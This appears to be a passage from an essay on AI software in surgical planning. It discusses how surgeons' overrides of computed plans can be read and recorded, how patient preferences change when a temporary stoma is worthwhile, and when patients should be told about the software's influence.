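Sánchez suggests studying override rates as a safety indicator, but a total rate is as hard to interpret as the unedited hip plans in Fujian. The pattern of overrides is more informative. The software probably has a fault if every surgeon in a department reduces the same implant size, but if only one does, it may be that surgeon's preference, and colleagues can ask about it.

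Leivaditis and colleagues want surgeons to record in the patient's chart why they made any major departure from a plan, which is reasonable and may matter if there is a lawsuit. But if surgeons must write a paragraph to reject a plan and can accept it with one click, tired surgeons will accept more plans. That incentive would disappear if surgeons were asked for a short reason whenever their first plan differed from the computed one, whichever they then chose. Departing from the plan must also be practical. In a survey that Harms cites, 62% of radiotherapy planners said automated plans were less useful because they were hard to modify.

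### The patient's part in the choice

Many plans depend partly on what the patient wants, though patients can't settle technical questions such as whether an implant should tilt by two more degrees. A patient considering a stoma, for example, has to weigh the certainty of living with a bag for some months against a lower risk of a serious leak.

Suppose a temporary stoma prevents 64% of leaks, as in the 2007 trial, and a patient considers a leak k times as bad as the stoma. Ignoring its other effects, the stoma is worthwhile if the risk of a leak is above 1/(0.64 × k). This threshold is about 16% for someone who considers a leak ten times as bad, and about 5% for someone who considers it 30 times as bad. If both have a predicted risk of 10%, the stoma is worthwhile only for the second, so using the same threshold for both would give one of them the wrong operation, even if the model is accurate.

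Patients should also know when software has meaningfully influenced the advice they get. Leivaditis and colleagues argue that the duty to explain grows with that influence, so a program that sharpens a scan needs less discussion than one that changes the recommended operation. They cite a survey of 1,000 people in which respondents thought it more important to be told about AI in diagnosis when it had contributed to the doctor's decision. If the surgeon's recommendation differs from the software's in a way that matters to the patient, the surgeon should describe both options and explain the difference.

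Most patients are asleep or sedated when the operator finds something unexpected, so the operator has to discuss possible changes to the plan with them beforehand. A surgeon who plans to operate without a stoma can explain that a failed air test would mean creating one, and ask whether the patient accepts that they might wake up with a bag. The surgeon can then depart from the plan without guessing what the patient would have wanted.
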